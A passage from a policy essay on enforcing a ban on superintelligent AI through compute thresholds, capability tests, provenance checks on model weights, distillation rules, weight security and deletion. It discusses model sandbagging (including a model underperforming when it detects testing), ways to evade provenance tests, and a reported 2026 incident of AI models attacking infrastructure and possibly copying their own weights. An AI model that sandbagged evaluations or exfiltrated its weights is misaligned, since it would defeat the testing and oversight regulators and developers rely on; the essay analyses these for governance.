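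The paper also found that the gains depend on scale. In very small runs of about 10^15 operations, all the innovations it tested made training only about eight times more efficient than with the older networks, while at the frontier the gain was in the thousands. If a country capped large runs, small ones might therefore catch up more slowly than the table implies. But this is an inference from past architectures, and the next important method could work best at small scale.

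### A first filter, or the offence itself

Supporters of compute thresholds have a good answer to most of these objections. They say the count should only decide whom officials examine, with danger judged by closer study. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes this view, arguing that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. Mistakes are tolerable in an initial filter, because the developer of a harmless model that gets caught can pay for an evaluation and carry on. Training compute is also easy to calculate, available before training and hard to keep low without limiting the model, and a threshold spares the thousands of small developers who come nowhere near it.

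Supporters accept that a filter also needs regular adjustment. The 2026 US bill would have the government revise its 10^25 figure every year, and Erben and colleagues recommend a review every six months. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 immediately, because they want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- or fivefold a year.

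A ban on superintelligence needs a compute threshold that falls over time, because the ban is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, and reaching that level takes less compute as methods improve. Suppose a reporting threshold and a ban threshold both start at 10^26 operations. If the reporting threshold rises fivefold each year to match growth in training compute, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If the ban threshold falls sixfold each year to match efficiency gains, it reaches 2.8 × 10^24, about 900 times lower. Legislators who copy a reporting law's threshold and update procedure could therefore end up with a ban that becomes more permissive every year.

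Lowering the limit creates a problem for a possession offence, because stored weights that were lawful when a company made them would become illegal, even though older methods had made them less capable than new weights with the same training compute. Erben and colleagues mention the date of development as a possible extra condition to exclude older models. A ban could therefore set a schedule, with a limit of 10^26 operations for weights completed in the first year and 1.7 × 10^25 for those completed in the second. Developers would know the limits in advance, but the schedule would assume a sixfold yearly rate of improvement in training methods, and the actual rate might turn out to be threefold or ninefold.

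Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, still defends a hard limit. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a legal maximum of 10^27 operations and a cap on how fast a system runs. He argues that a prohibition needs definitions as precise as possible, and that large amounts of computation, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and held by a few companies. Manufacturers can also build security features into chips that stop a processor once a user has used the licensed number of operations. He accepts that compute is a "very imperfect" proxy and wants the limit as a backstop, with liability and safety licensing for systems below it.

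Aguirre notes that better algorithms may call for lower compute limits, or make computation "largely irrelevant" so that governments have to regulate by risk or capability. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he writes that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same path. Recent estimates of this factor for language models are mostly higher. His proposal is best understood as a temporary measure, and it should be judged on whether the benefits of a few years' delay would outweigh its drawbacks.

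The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis, and that fixed numbers go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues concede much of this. They reply mainly that the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, so the threshold does not have to catch every such model.

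That reply works only for a law with such a power. A criminal ban could include one, but the regulator would have to test a set of weights, name it in a public order and give holders time to surrender or delete it, because nobody should go to prison for possessing a file that became illegal without warning. Hooker's objection about smaller models is harder to answer. Erben and colleagues themselves report that a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 per cent on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. One school test does not measure general ability, but they acknowledge that if developers could keep making large gains with so little compute, compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool.

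### Testing the weights directly

The obvious alternative to measuring training compute is to test what the weights can do. The law would set a score and ban any weights that reached it, however little compute was used to train them. This would cover efficient small models and keep Grok-3 and Llama legal. Erben and colleagues suggest combining a varied set of benchmarks into one score to reduce the influence of any single test.

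One drawback of testing for ability is that the weights must already exist, so a developer would learn that it had broken the law only after doing so. A legislature could require tests on checkpoints during training and an immediate halt when scores approach the limit. This would help more if ability grows smoothly than if a short period of reinforcement learning produces a sudden rise.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Erben and colleagues note that scores change with the wording of a question, the context and the method of reasoning the tester asks for. A model can fail a task that it would have managed with a better prompt. Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that designs a working cyberattack under observation has the ability to do so, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough.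 This means a regulator cannot safely certify a model because it failed a test, though a prosecutor can build a case on a success.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, makes failures even less trustworthy. A developer can cause it by training or instructing a model to do badly on questions that resemble the official ones. A sufficiently capable model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge, if it could detect that it was being tested and a low score served some aim it had acquired in training. The developer could also submit one set of weights for testing and deploy another, although an inspector who has both files can compare them exactly.

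An examiner who has the weights can do more about sandbagging than one who can only send questions. The examiner can, for example, fine-tune a copy briefly on the kind of task in question, which often brings out an ability that the model was trained to hide. In court, the defence would say that the examiner had taught the model the skill, much as Suno blamed GEMA's detailed prompts for the songs its model produced. The prosecution would have to show that so little training could not have created the ability.

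Compute and capability tests fail in different circumstances, so a ban could reasonably use both. Nobody could start a training run above the compute limit without permission, and weights from an unlicensed run would be illegal even without proof of what they can do. A capability test would cover weights trained below the limit, through public orders that name particular models. A developer with an efficient method could still produce dangerous weights before any regulator knew of them, but the largest runs, where new abilities have usually appeared first, would need approval in advance.

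Training compute would still be hard to prove once the weights had left the developer. An examiner can read the number of parameters from a seized file, and that number is N if the model uses all of them. But the file may not record D, the number of tokens the model was trained on, or the reinforcement learning that followed. Without the developer's logs, a prosecutor has to match the weights to a model whose training history the authorities already know.

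## Tracking weights that are copied, altered or deleted

An examiner can easily match a seized file to a known model if the file is an exact copy. The examiner runs both files through a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, whether the input is an email or Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Identical files always give the same string, and the chance that two different files share a string by accident is about 1 in 10^77. A regulator could publish the hashes of banned checkpoints without revealing any weights, and hosting companies could check every upload against the list.

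The method fails if anything in the file changes. If a holder raises one weight out of a trillion by a millionth, about half of the hash's 256 bits flip, and the new hash doesn't show that the files are related. Saving the tensors in a different order has the same effect, even though no weight changes. A hash list would catch careless holders, but anyone who knew about it could evade it in minutes.

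### Common alterations

Most people who alter weights want a model that is cheaper to run or better at a particular job, but their changes cause the same problem for an examiner as deliberate disguise.

| Alteration | Does the hash still match? | Can tests still find the origin? | Usual effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | No | Usually | Small loss, greater at very low precision |
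| Fine-tuning | No | Usually, even after long training | Adds, restores or removes particular abilities |
| Adapter in a separate file | Yes, for the base model | Yes, for the base model | Similar to fine-tuning |
| Merging | No | Often, if the examiner knows the likely parents | Hard to predict |
| Splitting across machines | No | Sometimes, from unencrypted parts | None once the parts work together |

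Lowering the precision, or quantization, moves each weight to the nearest point on a coarser grid:

w_q = s · round(w / s)

where s is the spacing of the grid. With a spacing of 0.02, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A roughly four-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

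Fine-tuning can change the numbers even less. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. It was numerically closer to Llama 2 than the compressed Mistral was to Mistral, although its makers had trained it to behave differently and the compression was meant to preserve behaviour. Under a statute that banned any file "substantially identical" to a listed one, a match would therefore be weak evidence of what the file can do.

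An adapter is a small file of extra weights that software adds to an unchanged base model. In the common type called LoRA, the software replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. The base file keeps its hash, so an inspector could find a well-known lawful model on one drive and a small adapter on another and overlook both. A ban would have to cover the pair and specify whether a person who holds both files possesses the banned weights before loading them together.

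Merging combines the weights of several models, often by taking a weighted average of each number. Bin Adil and Aamir worked backwards from one merged model, Monarch-7B, to estimate the proportions of its three parent models. Its maker had published them as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. They needed a list of candidate parents to do this, and their tool still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were too alike.

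Operators already split large models across machines to run them. People trying to evade a possession offence could keep the parts in different countries, so that nobody held a complete model. They could also scramble the weights with a random file of the same length and store the two files in different places. Each file alone would be indistinguishable from noise, but together they would restore the weights exactly. The law could treat anyone who knowingly controls a part under a shared plan as possessing the whole, but the evidence would have to come from messages and access records.

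### Testing for a common origin

Hashes cannot identify altered copies, so researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their developers separately drew the random numbers that fill each network before training, even if both models train on the same text.

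The test relies on the order of a network's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Similar units in two separately trained models therefore share positions only by chance. Fine-tuning seldom moves a unit's role elsewhere, so similar units in a model and its fine-tuned copy usually do share positions. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs share positions, and combines the results across layers. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as strong a match if the models were independent.

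Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 open models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10^-307 in the examples they report. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training budget. The test also linked Miqu-70B, which had leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

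Someone disguising a copy can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units. The researchers built a second test, which compares two sets of internal signals that the network multiplies together. Shuffling one set breaks the model unless the evader shuffles the other the same way, so the test checks whether both sets imply the same pairing of units. It separated the 69 related pairs of models from the 141 independent ones, and it still found the link after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. However, its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, and an evader could try untested alterations.

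The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to see whether similar training alone would produce a match. They found no strong match, but the second test gave a p-value of 0.027 at the last of four checkpoints. A court using the customary 5 per cent threshold would have wrongly concluded that the models were related. Real copies give p-values so small that courts could set a far stricter threshold and still detect them.

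A bigger problem for a ban is that the test cannot tell whether one model was derived from another or both were derived from the same base. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to turn a lawful open model into a banned one. Thousands of other people hold harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base, and all of them would match the banned weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to separate models that share a base from models that only come from the same series, which would help. But even a perfect record of a model's lineage would only show where it came from, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that the model itself was illegal.

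### Newer tests and their error rates

The 2026 results are mostly good, but the benchmarks are small. Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models with documented parents and found the right parent every time, with no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independent models in their benchmarks, which used small networks and the old model GPT-2. They also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated.

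These methods are less reliable on some altered models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two established parameter-based fingerprints showed much lower similarity for some heavily fine-tuned models, though the paper's own method still scored almost perfectly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of the four kinds of evidence their tool uses, and that the tool cannot handle an adversary with the resources to retrain a model.

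Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true error rate could be almost 3 per cent, assuming the comparisons were independent. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million repositories, so even a 1 per cent rate would produce about 29,000 false matches in a full scan. The first test from Zhu and colleagues is better suited to such a scan because its p-values are exact if the reference model was trained in a standard way. If officials required a p-value below 10^-12, the chance of even one false match in 2.9 million comparisons would be about 1 in 350,000.

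Courts would also need to know how similar unrelated models usually are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one from its rival Alibaba. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 that are typical of unrelated models. Their tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, which is a sensible limit for expert testimony too.

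All these tests require the suspect model's weights. If a company offers a model only as an online service, an investigator needs either a legal power to demand the weights or a test that works on outputs. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the 2025 Senate bill would require covered developers to hand over weights on request. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests based on outputs, but they require knowledge of the original model's training data. The examiner must also either collect a great deal of text from the suspect model or retrain a set of models.

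### When an altered copy counts as a new model

Even with a reliable test of origin, legislators have to decide what legal consequences follow from the result. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

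The rule applies only to outsiders, because anything the original provider does to its own model after the main training run remains part of the same model's lifecycle, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. Most modifiers fall below the threshold and escape the duties. Those above it have limited duties unless the model they modify has systemic risk. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company must meet all the obligations for such models, including notifying the Commission.

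This threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it would work badly in a ban. Fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute can remove a model's safeguards or bring out an ability it already had. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute. If officials assessed each company separately, none would reach the threshold, even though three of them together would have used 90 per cent.

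ECCN 4E091 and the FTC's deletion orders rely on descent instead, so they also cover altered copies. This closes the gap but can cover too much. Meta made its 1 and 3 billion parameter Llama 3.2 models partly by cutting down an 8 billion parameter Llama 3.1 model, and Zhu and colleagues could trace which layers had survived. If the larger model had been illegal, a pure descent rule would have banned the smaller ones too, no matter how limited their capabilities.

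A better clause would treat every altered copy of banned weights as banned until a regulator certified that it had lost the dangerous capability. It would also ban any weights that met the legal test themselves, whatever they came from. The first part puts the burden on the person who wants to keep a derivative, who is best placed to know what the alteration did. The second part covers a lawful model that someone has improved past the limit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the draft defines "material modification" separately. A ban would need a similar definition to keep trivial changes out of the certification queue.

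### Distillation

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying any of its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, collects the answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce them. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token v, the student can learn to match them by minimising

L = Σ_v p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

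which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Customers of an online service usually see only text, so they train the student on the text as if a person had written it.

The tests of origin do not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random numbers, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test based on weights can detect distillation. A test can also identify the wrong parent. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released small models made by fine-tuning other companies' open models on about 800,000 samples, most of them produced with its own R1. An examiner comparing weights would link one of these models to Alibaba's Qwen and find no trace of R1.

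The practice has become a political issue in the United States. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence in February 2026 of large campaigns by Chinese companies to extract capabilities from their models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a White House memorandum in April called these campaigns "deliberate" and "industrial-scale". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that a student model can inherit its teacher's capabilities without the safeguards.

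The U.S. Congress has two similar bills. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5252, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get round access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of activity, such as many coordinated accounts or questions concentrated on particular abilities.

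The Commerce Department would have 180 days to assess which foreign companies had carried out such attacks, and would publish a list of them. It would also add them to the Entity List, which restricts what US exporters may send them, and the president would have to freeze their property in the United States unless he granted a waiver. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its banking committee on 5 August 2026. The House version, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives the assessment to the State Department. A House committee advanced it in April, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

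S. 5252 acts against the attacker, but it neither makes the student's weights illegal to hold nor orders anyone to destroy them. It covers only foreign persons, so it would not apply to an American company that distilled a rival's model. It also conflates stealing weights with distillation. Its opening section lists "model weights" among the capabilities that foreigners acquire through extraction attacks, but a student learns from the teacher's answers, and its developer never receives the teacher's file. A weights ban would need to distinguish the two, because someone who steals the file holds the banned object, whereas distillation produces a new set of weights.

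The definition also depends on the owner's permission, so the bill would allow an owner to authorise a partner to distil its model. That suits a law against theft, though Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, thinks the House version still needs changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. In a superintelligence ban, permission would be irrelevant, because the owner's consent does not make a distilled model less dangerous.

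Distillation is a serious gap in any rule that relies on descent, but it may matter less to a ban on creation, because nobody can distil a superintelligent model until someone has built one. It would matter more if a developer built one secretly, or in a country outside the ban, and let others send it questions, since they could train a student model on its answers. The ban would then cover the student only if its own weights met the legal test, either by the compute used to train them or by what they can do.

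### Protecting weights from theft

A ban that allowed a few licensed exceptions, or that came after someone had already produced dangerous weights, would depend on keeping those weights in one place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for securing them. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

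| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and similar organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these |

RAND judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. A file whose theft could threaten humanity would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, so a ban that lets anyone keep such a file should require SL5.

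Public evidence suggests that leading developers were well short of it when they last described their defences in detail. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its most capable model, aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover the most sophisticated attackers, including some insiders. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the building, so that large weights take longer to steal. Kimi K3's checkpoint would take about 21 minutes to copy out at 10 gigabits per second and 144 days at 1 megabit per second. The same limit gives much less protection to a small model, which might be just as capable after a few years of better training methods.

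In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the attackers were AI models, which RAND's scale does not rank separately. By OpenAI's account, which Hansen cites, the models that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. A model able to do that might also be able to copy its own weights out, and it already runs inside the security perimeter.

The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the draft would require studies of weight security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* goes a little further by including a developer's "storage" of a frontier model among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk. That wording implies that a file can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, but neither text sets a security level that developers must reach.

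### Publication and deletion

Nobody can reliably recall weights after publication. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but no central server held the file. When a developer publishes weights deliberately, copies spread even faster, and many end up on offline drives.

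Officials could still make published weights harder to use by ordering hosting companies to remove them and forbidding cloud companies to run them. Because few people own a server that can hold Kimi K3, these measures would reduce casual use of a model that large. They would do little to stop a state or a wealthy company, and would hardly affect the use of a model small enough to run on a desktop computer. A ban should therefore treat publication as a separate and more serious offence than possession, and allow courts to block publication in advance.

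Deleting weights from one machine is technically simple, because an operator can overwrite or destroy the drive. An inspector can confirm the deletion without trusting the operator by using a method called proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for the data back. If the device returns all the data, it had no room left for the weights. The inspector must know the true size of the memory and cut the device off from other storage during the test.

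No such test can cover every copy, because an inspector cannot examine a drive that nobody has disclosed. In July 2013, staff at *The Guardian* destroyed computers holding files leaked by Edward Snowden while British intelligence officers watched. The destruction was thorough, but the paper had already told the government that copies existed abroad. A developer ordered to delete its weights under a ban could likewise wipe all its known servers while an employee kept a backup at home.

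Encryption offers the best chance of verifiable deletion. If a developer only ever stores weights in encrypted form, and keeps the keys in tamper-resistant chips, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies that nobody can find. This works only if no one ever saved an unencrypted version, so an encryption requirement would have to apply before training starts. For weights that already exist, officials would have to rely on inventories, access logs, sworn statements and rewards for whistleblowers. Together these could make a hidden copy risky to keep, but officials still could not show that none exists.

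### The comparison with fissile material

Supporters of strict controls often compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and a ban on possessing weights resembles a ban on possessing enriched uranium or plutonium. The comparison holds for production, because enriching uranium and training a frontier model both take large installations that inspectors can look for while the work is under way.

After production, it breaks down. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Its inspectors use a simple balance:

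unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Stealing plutonium lowers the closing stock, so the loss appears in the material balance, subject to measurement error, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place and the balance at zero. The thief can also make a thousand more copies of the file for the price of the drives, whereas someone who steals 8 kilograms of plutonium can't copy it.

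Deleting one copy of a weights file reduces the danger only if no other copy exists, whereas each tonne of weapons uranium that is diluted leaves a tonne less for bombs. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia converted 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons programme into fuel for American power stations, and both countries could measure what went in and what came out.

A closer nuclear parallel might be the design of a bomb, which spies can also copy. The nuclear control system has survived leaked designs because a design is useless without fissile material. Stolen weights are more dangerous than a stolen design because they already contain the result of training, the expensive part of the work, and the thief needs only the hardware to run them. Inspectors can count that hardware, but running a model takes much less of it than training one. AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight processors, so officials watching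 for installations of thousands of chips could catch someone training a comparable model but miss someone running a stolen copy.

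## Capability that a test of the weights alone misses

A model's performance depends on its weights, the scaffold around it, its inference compute (the arithmetic operations used to run it) and how many copies work at once. An operator can change the last three without changing the weights. For example, a thief who runs a stolen copy on eight processors has the same weights as the developer but may get much less out of them.

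### The objection step by step

The main objection to a weights ban can be set out as an argument:

1. What a deployed system can do depends on its weights, its scaffold, its inference compute and the number of copies.
2. A rule about weights fixes only the weights.
3. An operator can improve the rest after officials have tested the file.
4. The improvement can be large enough to take a model from below the legal limit to above it.
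5. A lawful file can therefore become a system that the ban was meant to prevent.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps, so the argument depends on the size of the gain in step 4. Let A(w, s, c, n) be the ability of weights w with scaffold s, inference compute c and n copies. An official who tests one copy with scaffold s₀ and compute c₀ understates that ability by

U(w) = max A(w, s, c, n) − A(w, s₀, c₀, 1)

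where the maximum covers every combination that somebody could afford. If the law bans weights that score L or more, the official will wrongly pass a model whose measured score is below L by no more than U. When U is small, the legislature can set the limit a little lower and the problem goes away. When U is large or unknown, a pass means very little.

A limit on training compute has the same weakness, even though applying it doesn't require running the model. Legislators set the limit based on what models of a given size can do with today's scaffolds and budgets.

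### An estimate from 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model and puts them on a common scale. If a model trained with C operations and helped by a technique scores as well on a benchmark as an unaided model trained with C′ operations, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ / C. Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and some were above 20. A technique with a gain of 5 would make a lawful model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations perform, on that benchmark, like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

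Many of the techniques involve fine-tuning, so a clause on altered copies could already cover them. The objection needs techniques that leave the weights alone, such as these:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times |
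| An agent scaffold that searches among possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| Sampling a million candidate programs instead of a thousand | Over 100 on a programming benchmark | 1,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of a gain on other tasks, whereas more training usually improves performance broadly. The figures come from old models, and developers have since trained models to reason step by step by default, so part of the gain that once came from prompting is now in the weights.

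### One model under two harnesses

A much more recent comparison, from September 2026, uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results for the same model under two scaffolds (testers call them harnesses) at six levels of reasoning effort.

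| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline comparison, 62.7 per cent against 99.9, uses the best result under each harness. The gap is about 36 points at the max setting and more than 80 at the low setting.

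The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. Two months earlier, OpenAI had been puzzled by the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again after each move. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and replaces old material with a summary, a step called compaction.

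These changes are ordinary, because OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. An official enforcing a weights ban who relied on the standard harness would have recorded 62.7 per cent for weights that score almost 100 per cent with the memory features their developer recommends. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize found that, on the games and settings both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

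The gap is weaker evidence that software can add ability to a model, because the adapter mostly removed a handicap. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and the standard harness removed that reasoning. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under them.

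Better weights also account for much of the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, replacing Sol's weights with Astra's raised the score by about 55 points, and changing the harness then added 37. When OpenAI gave Sol retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, still far below Astra's scores.

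A perfect score on these games does not establish superintelligence either. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is even a general intelligence.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims an even larger gap for Anthropic's Opus 5, with a score of 99.95 per cent using its own software against an official 30.16 per cent. Because the company is reporting on its own product, the claim should carry little weight without independent confirmation.

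The choice of harness also affects scores in more practical work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a collection of such results, includes a test in which models repair faults in real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks with a harness built for software repair and 34 per cent with a general one. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. The harnesses differ in many ways, so these figures don't show which part makes the difference.

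More careful measurement can shrink the apparent effect of a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reran models in an unchanged harness to measure how much scores vary by chance, then compared three harnesses. None led consistently on a set of hard tasks, and an advantage measured on one model did not carry over to another. An official therefore can't assume that the best harness for one model will also be the best for the next.

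### Longer runs of the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how models with fixed weights perform as their token budget grows. The budget includes the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's hacking exercises only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

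AISI later measured this in human working time. Its paper *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, this time horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, the institute's standard budget in earlier work, and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours with a budget below 30 million tokens.

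The gain depends heavily on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple scaffold throughout.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
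| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous, so raising them reveals less additional capability. By contrast, HealthBench scores barely changed even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

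AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Longer runs could therefore improve hacking a great deal while leaving medical advice unchanged. That may not push a model past a ban's test of "most domains", but it could push it past a test for one dangerous ability, such as breaking into protected infrastructure, a precursor in the 2026 US bill.

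In the cyber tests and in half of the other trials, the testing software also showed the model whether each answer was right. That help is unrealistic for many questions, but someone attacking a real computer does find out whether the attack worked.

### Repeated attempts at open problems

Operators can also run a model several times on the same task and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

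1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 70 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and about a 98 per cent chance in ten. If its chance on each attempt is zero, repetition does not help. The operator also needs a way to recognise the right answer.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark provides an example. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, and a computer checks every proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and the others solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied scaffolds raised Astra's total to 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the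 official run of one attempt per problem.

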